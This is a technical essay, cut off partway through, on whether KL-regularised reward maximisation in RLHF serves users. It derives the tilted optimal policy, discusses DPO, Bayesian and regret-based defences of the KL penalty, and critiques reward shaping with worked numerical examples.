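# Does KL-regularised reward maximisation serve users? The objective, its critics and the alternatives

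## How a model is trained against a learned preference score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model trained only to predict text continues a prompt in whatever way its training text makes likely, which is often not what the user wanted. In RLHF, people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built an early version at OpenAI using GPT-2. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe RLHF as the dominant approach to aligning language models with human values.

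Researchers dispute whether the method gives users what they value. Some critics blame habits the model keeps from its earlier training. Others blame errors in the learned score, the use of a single score for people who want different things, or the assumption that answers people approve of are good for them. Most of these critics are arguing about one short formula and its inputs.

### From comparisons to a reward model

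In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for acting. For a language model, it is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to each prompt x. The base policy π₀, which many papers call the reference policy, is the model before preference training. It is usually a fine-tuned model rather than a raw text predictor. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a first phase in which developers produce π₀ by fine-tuning the pretrained model on good examples of the task, such as dialogues or summaries.

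Labellers then see responses sampled from π₀, usually two at a time, and pick the one they think best. Ziegler and colleagues showed four, so that labellers compared more responses for each prompt they read. They asked labellers to choose a response rather than score each one because people in their early experiments found it hard to give consistent scores.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry on paired comparisons. If u(y) is the utility of response y to the person choosing, the probability that they pick y over y′ is

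σ(κ · [u(y) − u(y′)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two utilities are equal. The coefficient κ, the choice sharpness, measures how reliably choices follow differences in utility. If two responses have utilities 1 and 2, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at κ = 1 and more than 99% of the time at κ = 5. As κ approaches zero, that probability approaches 50%. Actual labellers often disagree. When Ziegler and his co-authors judged sets of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

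Fitting the reward model means finding the function r(x, y) that makes the recorded choices most probable. For a comparison with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, the training loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which is large when r ranks the pair the wrong way round and small when it ranks them correctly with a wide gap. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 pick the second. The best-fitting gap in reward is then ln(73/27), or 0.99. (If all 100 picked the second, no finite gap would fit best, since a wider one would always fit a little better.) In practice r is a neural network, often the language model itself with a new final layer that outputs one number, so it also scores prompts and responses that nobody has compared.

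The fit has no separate term for κ, so with unlimited comparisons from one person who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, r equals κ·u plus a constant for each prompt. The constant has no effect, because the choice probabilities and the later optimisation depend only on differences in r between responses to the same prompt.

### The penalty and the objective

Given r, the obvious next step is to adjust the policy until its expected reward is as high as possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out where that ends: the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, even if r is perfectly accurate. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from π₀, and they measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

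KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over responses y.

A case with two responses shows how it behaves. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, imagine a political question to which the base policy gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. If training moves the policy to an even split, the divergence is

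0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. It is also lopsided. A policy that always gave the left-leaning answer would sit just 0.105 nats from the base policy, and one that always gave the neutral answer would sit 2.30 nats away. Moving probability on to responses that the base policy rarely gives is expensive, and moving any on to a response that the base policy never gives costs an infinite amount.

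The standard objective subtracts this divergence from the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

with the average running over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β is the KL strength. It is a price, the amount of reward that each additional nat of departure has to bring in before it is worth making. Ziegler and colleagues implement it by subtracting β · ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] from the reward of every sampled response, which averages out to β·KL, and they pass the result to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm. They found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could finish at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let a controller adjust β, raising it by up to 2% at each update when the policy had overshot the target and lowering it by up to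 2% when it had fallen short.

Notation varies between papers. Here β always means KL strength, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀, and κ always means choice sharpness. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, multiply the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β lets the policy move further from π₀. Gölz and colleagues use β for choice sharpness.

### The tilted policy

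The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes a few lines of algebra. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Both terms of J are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · { r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] }.

Now write r(y) as β · ln exp(r(y)/β), which changes nothing, and merge the logarithms:

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · ln[ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ].

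The quantity π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is the tilted policy. It starts from the base probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescales. Putting it back into the previous line gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖πᵦ).

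Z does not depend on π, so training can affect only the last term of J. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. J therefore has a unique maximum at π = πᵦ, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β·KL(π‖πᵦ), as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also notes. A real network may be unable to represent πᵦ. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising J then means finding the policy with the smallest KL(π‖πᵦ) among those the network can represent.

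The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and through control theory in the 2000s. Dymetman remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

In the political example, suppose the user's utility is 1 for the left-leaning answer and 2 for the neutral one, and the reward equals the utility. At β = 1, the unscaled weights are 0.9·e = 2.446 and 0.1·e² = 0.739. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The user prefers the neutral answer but receives it less than a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues give these figures for β = 1; the other rows below follow from the same formula.

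| KL strength β | Probability of neutral answer | Expected utility | KL from base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 1.58 |
| near 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(1/β), whatever those odds were under the base policy. At β = 1, odds of 1 to 9 become about 2.7 to 9, and even odds become about 2.7 to 1.

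The effect of β also depends on choice sharpness, κ. If the learned reward is κ·u plus a constant, the tilting factor is exp(κ·u/β), so only the ratio κ/β matters. The same β therefore tilts the policy more when the labellers were consistent than when they were erratic. Ziegler and colleagues rescale the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the original model. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, this cancels κ, so β is set relative to the spread of utility among the original model's responses.

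### The most reward for a given departure

πᵦ also has the highest expected reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the base policy. Several of the later disputes depend on this property.

To prove this, let D be the divergence of πᵦ from π₀, and let π be any other policy whose divergence K is at most D. By the derivation above, J is higher for πᵦ than for π by β·KL(π‖πᵦ). Adding back the penalties, β·D and β·K, shows that πᵦ has the higher expected reward by β·KL(π‖πᵦ) + β·(D − K). If the two policies are equally far from π₀, the second term is zero and the gap is β·KL(π‖πᵦ). The gap is positive in either case, so any policy with more expected reward than πᵦ must lie further from π₀ than πᵦ does.

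The tilted policy has the highest expected reward of any policy at the same divergence from the base. With only two responses this is close to trivial, since at most two policies share any given divergence, so consider three responses with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. One way to improve on the base is to discard the worst response whenever it comes up and sample again. This filtering gives probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, an expected reward of 1.40 and a divergence of 0.693 nats. The tilted policy at the same divergence has β of about 0.62, probabilities of roughly 0.07, 0.22 and 0.71, and an expected reward of 1.64. It earns more because it leaves a little probability on the worst response and moves much more to the best one.

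The standard objective penalises KL divergence, but papers often cap it instead. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the solution under a cap is also a tilted policy and that it is unique, with β set so that the divergence equals the cap. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives the same formula using convex optimisation, with 1/β as the quantity to tune. The formula applies only when the cap binds. In the political example, a cap above 2.30 nats would never bind, because the policy could give the neutral answer every time without reaching it.

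When a single β is used across many prompts, the penalty per unit of divergence is the same on all of them, and the result concerns average reward at a given average divergence. The tilted policy departs substantially from π₀ on prompts where the rewards differ widely and very little where they are nearly equal. Setting a separate limit on divergence for each prompt would generally require a separate β for each.

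Yang and colleagues add the converse that if a policy stays within the ceiling and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible, its divergence from πᵦ is at most ε/β. So a training method that comes close to the best trade-off between reward and KL has approximately produced the tilted policy, however it works internally.

These results concern expected r, whatever r is used. Of all policies at its distance from the base, πᵦ has the highest expected r, even if r is mistaken. It is the best of those policies for users if r is what they value.

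### Reaching the same policy without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for πᵦ can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β · ln[πᵦ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x), so every policy is the tilted policy for some reward. Z(x) is infeasible to compute for a real language model because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β · ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Training on the comparisons then adjusts the policy directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty enters the loss implicitly, through π₀, rather than as a separate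 term. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the same tilted policy that reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning aims to reach. In practice the two methods can produce different policies. Rafailov and colleagues tuned models to write positive film reviews, a task where a classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL than PPO did, even when PPO had access to the true reward, so PPO had evidently not reached the optimum that the two methods share.

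### What "user utility" can mean

We have so far used reward and utility interchangeably, but they match only under assumptions that depend on whose utility we mean and at what time.

Utility can mean how much a particular user values a response. Wang and colleagues use it this way in their example, where a provider learns a reward r from a user's own preference data and treats it as a proxy for that user's utility function u. During optimisation, the objective J then contains r where it ought to contain u. How much harm this does depends on how well r matches u on the responses that the trained policy produces, which may differ from those the user compared. Ziegler and colleagues worried about this shift, and in some experiments they kept collecting new comparisons from the changing policy and refitting the reward model during training.

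The target can also be the average utility over all users, which is the mean of uᵢ(y) over the population. In the model used by Gölz and colleagues, each user i has their own utilities uᵢ(y), on a scale from 0 to 1, and makes their own Bradley–Terry choices. The pipeline pools these choices and fits one r, as though they all came from what Gölz and colleagues call a single "mythical user". Here the target is replaced earlier, when r is fitted, and more data does not correct this. When 60% of comparisons favour a response, everyone may share a weak preference for it, or most people may like it while a minority strongly dislike it. The single-reward model treats the two situations alike because it models disagreement between people as noise in one person's choices.

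The broadest sense is later welfare, meaning how well things go for the user after they have read the answer and acted on it. No step in the pipeline measures this. Even before any fitting, a labeller's judgement on reading a response replaces the response's eventual effect on someone. Ziegler and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when they trained models to summarise. Their tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred the results even to reference summaries that people had written. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the models had learned to pass that test. They also warned that evaluating a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it can show that the model fits those labellers' judgements, but not that the judgements "capture what we really care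 about".

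## The case for the standard objective

Defenders of the KL penalty start from the fact that, without it, the policy ends up giving only the top-scoring response, even if the reward is accurate. This happens because expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so moving probability to a higher-scoring response always raises it. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and add that better exploration would not prevent it. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and more repetitive. But none of those systems had a perfect reward, so the evidence cannot show that collapse on to a truly best response would be bad.

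Users may not need a full distribution over outputs. Someone who wants a document translated wants one good translation. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and give two reasons for keeping the distribution. It lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and the most probable output is often poor. In question answering, for instance, sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer works better. The second reason doesn't quite answer the objection, because the most probable output and the highest-reward output are different things.

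A stronger argument for the KL term is that it preserves variety. A person who asks ten times for a bakery name and gets the same excellent name each time has reason to complain. No reward that scores each response alone can fix this, however accurate, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities the policy assigns to responses. The KL term is curved, so the best policy spreads its probability over many responses. A sceptic can reply that developers who want variety should score batches of responses for it, since staying near the base policy preserves only the variety that policy already had.

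### The base policy as a prior

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty turns reward maximisation into Bayesian inference. The base policy π₀ is the prior, a distribution over responses before anyone consults the reward. They then introduce an event O, "optimality", and stipulate its probability given a response y:

P(O | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so r must never be positive. Subtracting the highest reward from all the others ensures this and leaves the tilted policy unchanged. (Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and absorb other values into r.) Bayes' theorem then gives

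P(y | O) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / P(O),

which is the tilted policy πᵦ, with P(O) as the normalising constant Z.

We can sample exactly from πᵦ by drawing responses from the base policy and keeping each one with probability exp(r(y)/β). In the previous section's political example at β = 1, 1,000 draws contain about 100 neutral answers and 900 left-leaning ones. All the neutral answers are kept. The left-leaning answers have a reward one unit lower, so a fraction 1/e of them, or about 331, are kept. Neutral answers therefore make up 100 of the 431 kept responses, the same 23% calculated earlier.

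Sampling this way is wasteful when few responses are accepted, so developers train a network to imitate the posterior. Variational inference does this by maximising a lower bound on ln P(O). The standard objective, divided by β, is such a bound. Since P(O) is Z, the earlier derivation of the tilted policy shows that J(π)/β is below ln P(O) by exactly KL(π‖πᵦ). Raising J therefore brings the policy closer to the posterior.

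For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit is separating two steps. Developers first decide which distribution they want and then choose how to approximate it, and a model can go wrong at either step. They also doubt that reward maximisation explains why RLHF works. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the divergence, whereas generative distributional control gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution, even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. That comparison supports keeping a target distribution, but the reward is no less important, since it still shapes the target.

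In one set of RLHF experiments at Anthropic, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The tilted policy explains this only in part. If the rewards of base-policy responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, tilting raises the mean reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s·√(2·KL). Real training runs seem to follow a curve of roughly this shape, although other training paths could produce one too.

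### What kind of evidence a reward is

In some cases exp(r/β) is evidence in the ordinary sense. If the only requirement is that a dialogue system never curses, the likelihood is 1 for text without curses and 0 for all other text, and the posterior is the base policy restricted to text without curses. Korbak and colleagues also consider a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r/β) equals that probability, and the posterior is the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

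A reward fitted to comparisons is an unusual kind of evidence, because the developer decides how much it counts by choosing β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y) − r(y′)) is the odds that a labeller picks y over y′. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds are the base policy's odds multiplied by the labeller's. Setting β = 0.5 squares the labeller's odds, as if two independent labellers had supplied the same evidence, and setting β = 0.1 counts that evidence ten times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on settings such as β.

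More data does not sharpen this posterior either. A Bayesian is usually more certain after a million observations than after a hundred. Here, further comparisons make r more accurate, but once r has settled, the tilt exp(r/β) stops changing. The tilt therefore measures how heavily the developer wants preferences to count against the base policy's habits, not how much anyone has learned about which response is better.

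### Why defer to the base policy

The more practical argument is that the base policy contains information the reward model lacks. It has learned from a vast amount of text what fluent sentences look like and which statements usually go together, whereas the reward model has learned from a much smaller set of human choices. Korbak and colleagues call the reward model a proxy that is always limited in its ability to fit human feedback, and they note that policies can exploit its mistakes. The feedback is also noisy. They cite two RLHF projects in which labellers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

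The penalty on each response, β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], grows as π₀(y) shrinks, so it discourages text that is improbable under the base policy. Suppose a garbled response is e⁵⁰ times less likely under the base policy than a sensible one. At β = 0.1, the reward model would have to score the garbled response 5 units higher than the sensible one before the tilted policy gave the two equal probability.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting cannot multiply or divide any response's probability by more than exp(1/β), however wrong the reward is. If the base policy produces some class of terrible responses once in a million times, the tilted policy produces them at most 55 times in a million at β = 0.25. At β = 0.1 the limit is about 2%, and at β = 0.05 it offers no protection.

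The KL penalty also discourages excellent responses that the base policy rarely gives. Korbak and colleagues themselves list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the things that language models learn from their training data, and the penalty protects these along with grammar. A single β also applies the same penalty strength whether or not the reward model is reliable. Deferring to the base policy makes most sense if the responses it gives low probability are mostly bad, or are ones that the reward model cannot judge.

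### Learning the reward while using it

So far r has been fixed. Developers often collect comparisons in rounds, and theorists have recently studied whether a learner using the standard objective does well when its own policy supplies some of the responses being compared. In each round of the procedure that Wu and colleagues study, the learner samples a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the base policy. A labeller picks between the responses, the learner refits the reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, and the next policy is the tilted policy for the new fit. The procedure is called greedy because it treats the fitted reward as correct. Earlier algorithms added a bonus for responses whose reward was uncertain, to explore them, but calculating such a bonus takes a lot of computation for large models.

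The guarantee needs several assumptions. Labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. (Wu and colleagues also prove a version for general preferences, with no underlying reward.) The learner must find the best fit and its tilted policy exactly, and π₀ and β never change. Performance is measured by KL-regularised regret, the sum over rounds of

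J(πᵦ*) − J(π_t),

where πᵦ* is the tilted policy for the true reward and π_t is the policy that supplies the first response in round t. Wu and colleagues show that with high probability this sum grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds T. The worst-case rate for ordinary reward maximisation is √T. After a million rounds, and ignoring constants, that is 14 against 1,000.

The penalty causes the difference because it makes J curved near its maximum, so a small error in the fitted reward lowers J by an amount proportional to the error squared. The squared error falls roughly as 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as ln T. The penalty also keeps the probability of every response that the base policy might give above zero, so the policy explores without a bonus.

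For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues show that a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε is enough to come within ε of the best J, provided the data covers the base policy's responses well. (Gölz and colleagues find that a match between data and base policy also helps RLHF when users differ.) The constant grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In their Bradley–Terry theorem, Wu and colleagues include the factor (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and about 194,000 at β = 0.25. The theorem gives a sufficient number of comparisons, not a necessary one, but the dependence on β also appears in experiments. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes a term for the complexity of the reward class from the online guarantee but keeps an exponential factor in 1/β. In its toy problem, with three prompts, three responses and directly observed rewards over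 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than an algorithm with an exploration bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate, but higher regret when the penalty was very weak.

A policy can have low regret of this kind without having high utility. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) points out that each term of the sum equals β·KL(π_t‖πᵦ*), so it measures distance from the ideal tilted policy. In the political example at β = 1, a policy that always gave the neutral answer, which the user prefers, would incur a regret of 1.46 per round, compared with only 0.26 for one that always gave the left-leaning answer.

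Kang proposes a measure closer to what a user would care about. Temperature-zero regret is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, instead of the best one, among those the base policy can produce. Kang proves that the expected total stays bounded however long online learning runs, and that when learning from a fixed set of comparisons, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the size of the set. Both results assume that, for every candidate reward function and essentially every prompt, the best response beats the runner-up by at least some fixed margin. This is hard to satisfy across all possible texts, where the runner-up may differ from the best by only a comma. Kang reads the condition as applying to distinguishable candidates, and the accompanying simulation has only six responses per prompt. The loss in that simulation fell almost to zero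 well before round 100, but Kang had selected the problem for its clear margin.

This result is in some tension with the Bayesian defence. A policy that always gives the top-ranked response is the collapsed policy that Korbak and colleagues warn against. It also loses the exp(1/β) protection, since the base policy may almost never produce the top-ranked response. A developer could still keep the penalty while collecting comparisons and drop it when answering users, but that would justify the objective only as a way to learn a reward, because a different method would serve the users.

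### From a posterior to a benefit

The Bayesian reading has a gap in the same place. The posterior P(y | O) is the probability that a response was y, given that it was good, but a user who wants a good answer cares about P(O | y), the probability that a response is good, given that it is y. In the political example at β = 1, P(O | y) is 1 for the neutral answer and 0.37 for the left-leaning one. The left-leaning answer is still more than three times as likely under the posterior, because the base policy produces it so much more often.

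Sampling from a posterior is seldom the best way to act, even when the posterior describes exactly what someone is uncertain about. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a person who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while one who guesses heads on a random 70% of throws is right 58% of the time. Korbak and colleagues derive the tilted policy from a prior and a likelihood they stipulate, so their derivation cannot base the policy on anyone's utility.

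A defender can accept that β should be close to zero if r were the user's utility and nothing else mattered. The reason for a positive β is distrust of r, or concern for something r leaves out, such as variety. If there is a reason to limit departure from the base policy, the tilted policy earns the most reward possible within that limit. Some users also want the distribution itself, such as a researcher who wants a model to reproduce the range of things people would write.

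Another defence of the penalty is that it makes a crude allowance for errors in the reward model. Labellers mostly compare responses drawn from the base policy or something near it, so the reward model is least tested on responses that the base policy rarely gives, and the penalty discourages those responses more. I think this is the best argument for the penalty, but its strength depends on whether the reward model is actually unreliable on rare responses, and it need not be. In the political example, 18% of pairs drawn from the base policy contain one neutral answer and one left-leaning answer. A thousand comparisons would include about 180 such pairs, and with labellers choosing the neutral answer in 73% of them, their preference would be clear. At β = 1 the trained model would still give the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and ten million more comparisons would not change that.

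## The case that the base policy's bias should be offset by reshaping the reward

In the political example, the user gets the neutral answer only 23% of the time, even though the reward equals the user's utility, because the KL term keeps the policy close to a base policy that favours the left-leaning answer nine to one. Wang and colleagues conclude that even a developer who knows a user's utility perfectly should use a different reward. They try a reward of 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one, still at β = 1. The weights become 0.9 and 0.1·e³ = 2.009, which raises the neutral answer's probability to 0.69 and the user's expected utility from 1.23 to 1.69.

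*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traced a bias to KL regularisation and proposed a different regulariser. The later remedy from Wang and colleagues keeps the KL penalty and changes the reward instead.

### The reward as a move in a game

Wang and colleagues model the pipeline as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower then chooses the best response. The leader knows the user's utility u and picks a reward r. The follower is the language model, which responds with the tilted policy for r. Because the leader can predict that response, it can choose the r that leads to the highest expected u. Wang and colleagues compare this to contract design in economics, where an employer sets payments to get the best work out of an employee, and those payments need not equal what the work is worth.

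With no limit on r, the leader would put an enormous reward on the best response and the policy would produce almost nothing else. Wang and colleagues therefore require every reward to lie between 0 and a bound B. They argue that large rewards push the policy towards text that scores well but reads badly, whereas an employer caps payments because money is scarce. They steered Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with an unbounded reward and gradually lowered β from 2 to 0.5. The average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the base model's fell below 40%. Capping the reward kept that share higher.

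The bound also limits the KL divergence, though loosely. A policy that tilts whole responses can move at most B/β nats from the base policy. For methods that steer one token at a time, Wang and colleagues prove a ceiling of T·B/β, where T is the maximum number of tokens. One of their experiments uses B = 15 and β = 2, which would give a 128-token response a ceiling of 960 nats.

### Why the best bounded reward is a threshold

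Suppose the leader raises the reward of one response y slightly. The tilted policy gives y more probability and takes it from the other responses in proportion to what they had. The user's expected utility then changes at the rate

(1/β) · π(y) · [u(y) − E(u)],

where E(u) is the expected utility that the policy currently delivers. The rate is positive if y is better than that average and negative if it is worse. The leader should therefore raise the reward of every better-than-average response to B and lower the reward of every worse-than-average one to 0. Only a response exactly at the average can have a reward in between. The optimal reward is

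r*(y) = B if u(y) > m*, and 0 if u(y) < m*.

The threshold m* must equal the expected utility of the policy that the reward produces. Suppose three responses have base probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1, with B = 1 and β = 0.5. A reward of B multiplies a response's weight by e², or 7.39. If the leader rewards only the best response, the expected utility is 0.524. The middle response has a higher utility than that, 0.6, so the leader should reward it too. Doing so raises the expected utility to 0.557. The middle response is still above this average and the worst is still below it, so m* = 0.557.

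Wang and colleagues find m* with a helper function,

F(m) = E[w(y) · (u(y) − m)],

which averages over responses from the base policy. The weight w(y) is exp(B/β) if u(y) is at least m, and 1 otherwise. F falls steadily as m rises and crosses zero only at m*, so a developer can find m* by bisection, halving the interval that contains it at each step. In the three-response example, F(0.5) is 0.17, so m* is higher than 0.5. F(0.75) is −0.37 and F(0.625) is −0.17, so it is lower than both. F(0.5625) is −0.02, which leaves m* between 0.5 and 0.5625. Nobody can average over every possible text, so in practice the developer samples some responses for each prompt and averages over those.

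A hard threshold is fragile, because a tiny change in a response's score can move its reward from 0 to B. It also gives the same reward to every response on the same side. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a soft version,

r(y) = B · σ(α · [u(y) − m*]),

where α, the shaping strength, sets how steeply the reward rises around the threshold. At α = 0 every response earns B/2 and the base policy stays as it was. As α grows, the soft reward approaches the hard one. They state that if the utility itself lies between 0 and B, some value of α serves the user at least as well as handing over the utility. (The claim fails in one marginal case. If the utility only takes the values 0 and B, it is already the optimal reward, and a soft reward never quite reaches either value.) A poor choice of α can make things worse. In the three-response example, the true utility gives an expected utility of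 0.541, while the soft reward gives 0.485 at α = 5 and overtakes the true utility only at about α = 13.

### Shaping compared with a smaller β

The reward and β affect the tilted policy only through the ratio r/β, so a gap of 3 between two rewards at β = 1 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 1/3. In the political example, a developer who uses the true utility as the reward and sets β to 1/3 gets the same policy as Wang and colleagues do by shaping the reward, with the same expected utility of 1.69. Both methods raise the KL divergence from about 0.07 nats to 1.00.

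The improvement in that example comes entirely from letting the policy move further. It also requires a bound B of at least 3, although the two utilities differ by only 1. If B were 1, the threshold rewards would be 0 and 1, which are the true utilities minus a constant, so shaping would change nothing.

With three responses, shaping does something that a smaller β cannot. The table continues the earlier example.

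| Reward handed over | β | Probabilities of the three responses | Expected utility | KL from base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | – | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.220 | 0 |
| True utility | 0.5 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.541 | 0.34 |
| Threshold reward, B = 1 | 0.5 | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 0.557 | 0.45 |
| True utility | 0.477 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.37 | 0.557 | 0.37 |
| True utility | 0.434 | 0.28, 0.32, 0.40 | 0.592 | 0.45 |

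At β = 0.5, maximising the threshold reward gives a higher expected utility, 0.557, than maximising the true utility, and both stay within the bound. But the threshold reward also moves the policy further from the base, to a divergence of 0.45 nats. If the developer lowers β until the true utility produces the same divergence, expected utility reaches 0.592. The true utility can also reach 0.557 at a divergence of only 0.37 nats. No choice of numbers would reverse this, because the tilted policy for u has the highest expected u of any policy with the same divergence.

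The threshold policy does worse at equal KL because it multiplies the weights of the middle and best responses by the same factor, 7.39. The middle response therefore stays twice as likely as the best one, as in the base policy. The true utility gives the best response a larger boost.

### What the bound limits

The threshold reward is still optimal for the problem that Wang and colleagues set. When rewards lie between 0 and B, training can change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most exp(B/β). Conversely, any policy that keeps every such change within that limit is the tilted policy for some reward between 0 and B, so the theorem identifies the best policy within the limit. The policy in the last row of the table exceeds that limit because, at β = 0.434, the odds between the best and worst responses change by a factor of 10, compared with 7.39 for the threshold reward.

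If the bound rises enough to allow a factor of 10, shaping again gives higher expected utility, 0.595 against 0.592, but its divergence is then 0.56 nats. A developer who wants to limit the largest change in odds should use a threshold, and one who wants to limit KL should use the true utility with a suitable β. Wang and colleagues want B to stop the policy from moving too far in KL, and the threshold is an inefficient way to do that.

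Shaping might also help someone who cannot change β, such as a company that supplies a reward to another company's training service. But the supplier could get the effect of a smaller β by multiplying its reward by three, unless the service clips large rewards. If it does, the supplier faces the problem that the theorem solves.

Wang and colleagues offer a different reply to the suggestion that shaping the reward is equivalent to changing β. Their threshold depends on the prompt, so their method "approximately induces a customized reward strength for each prompt", while tuning β sets one strength for every prompt. This difference is real, but it does not help a user whose utility is known, because maximising that utility with a single β already gives the highest average utility for a given average divergence.

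For example, two prompts might each have two answers that are equally likely under the base policy. The answers differ in utility by 0.1 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second. At B = 1 and β = 1, the hard threshold gives the better answer a probability of 0.73 on both prompts. This raises average utility by 0.127 over the base policy, at a divergence of 0.111 nats per prompt. Using the true utility as the reward, with β at about 0.66, gives the better answers probabilities of 0.54 and 0.82. The average divergence is the same, but average utility rises by 0.161.

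Varying the regularisation strength between prompts makes more sense if the same reward gap means different things on different prompts. If labellers choose less consistently on technical questions than on simple ones, the learned gaps will be smaller on the technical questions even if users care just as much about the answers. Giving every prompt the same range of rewards would partly correct this. But this argument only supports reshaping a flawed reward, not the original claim that a perfect reward needs reshaping.

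### Tests on language models

Wang and colleagues tested the soft version with two methods that steer a model as it generates text, without changing its weights. The first, alignment as reward-guided search (ARGS), takes the ten most likely next tokens at each step, scores the partial response each would create, and adds that score divided by β to the token's log-probability. The second, controlled decoding (CD), uses a network that predicts the reward of the finished response. In both methods, the model then picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, so its output is not a draw from the tilted policy in the theorem.

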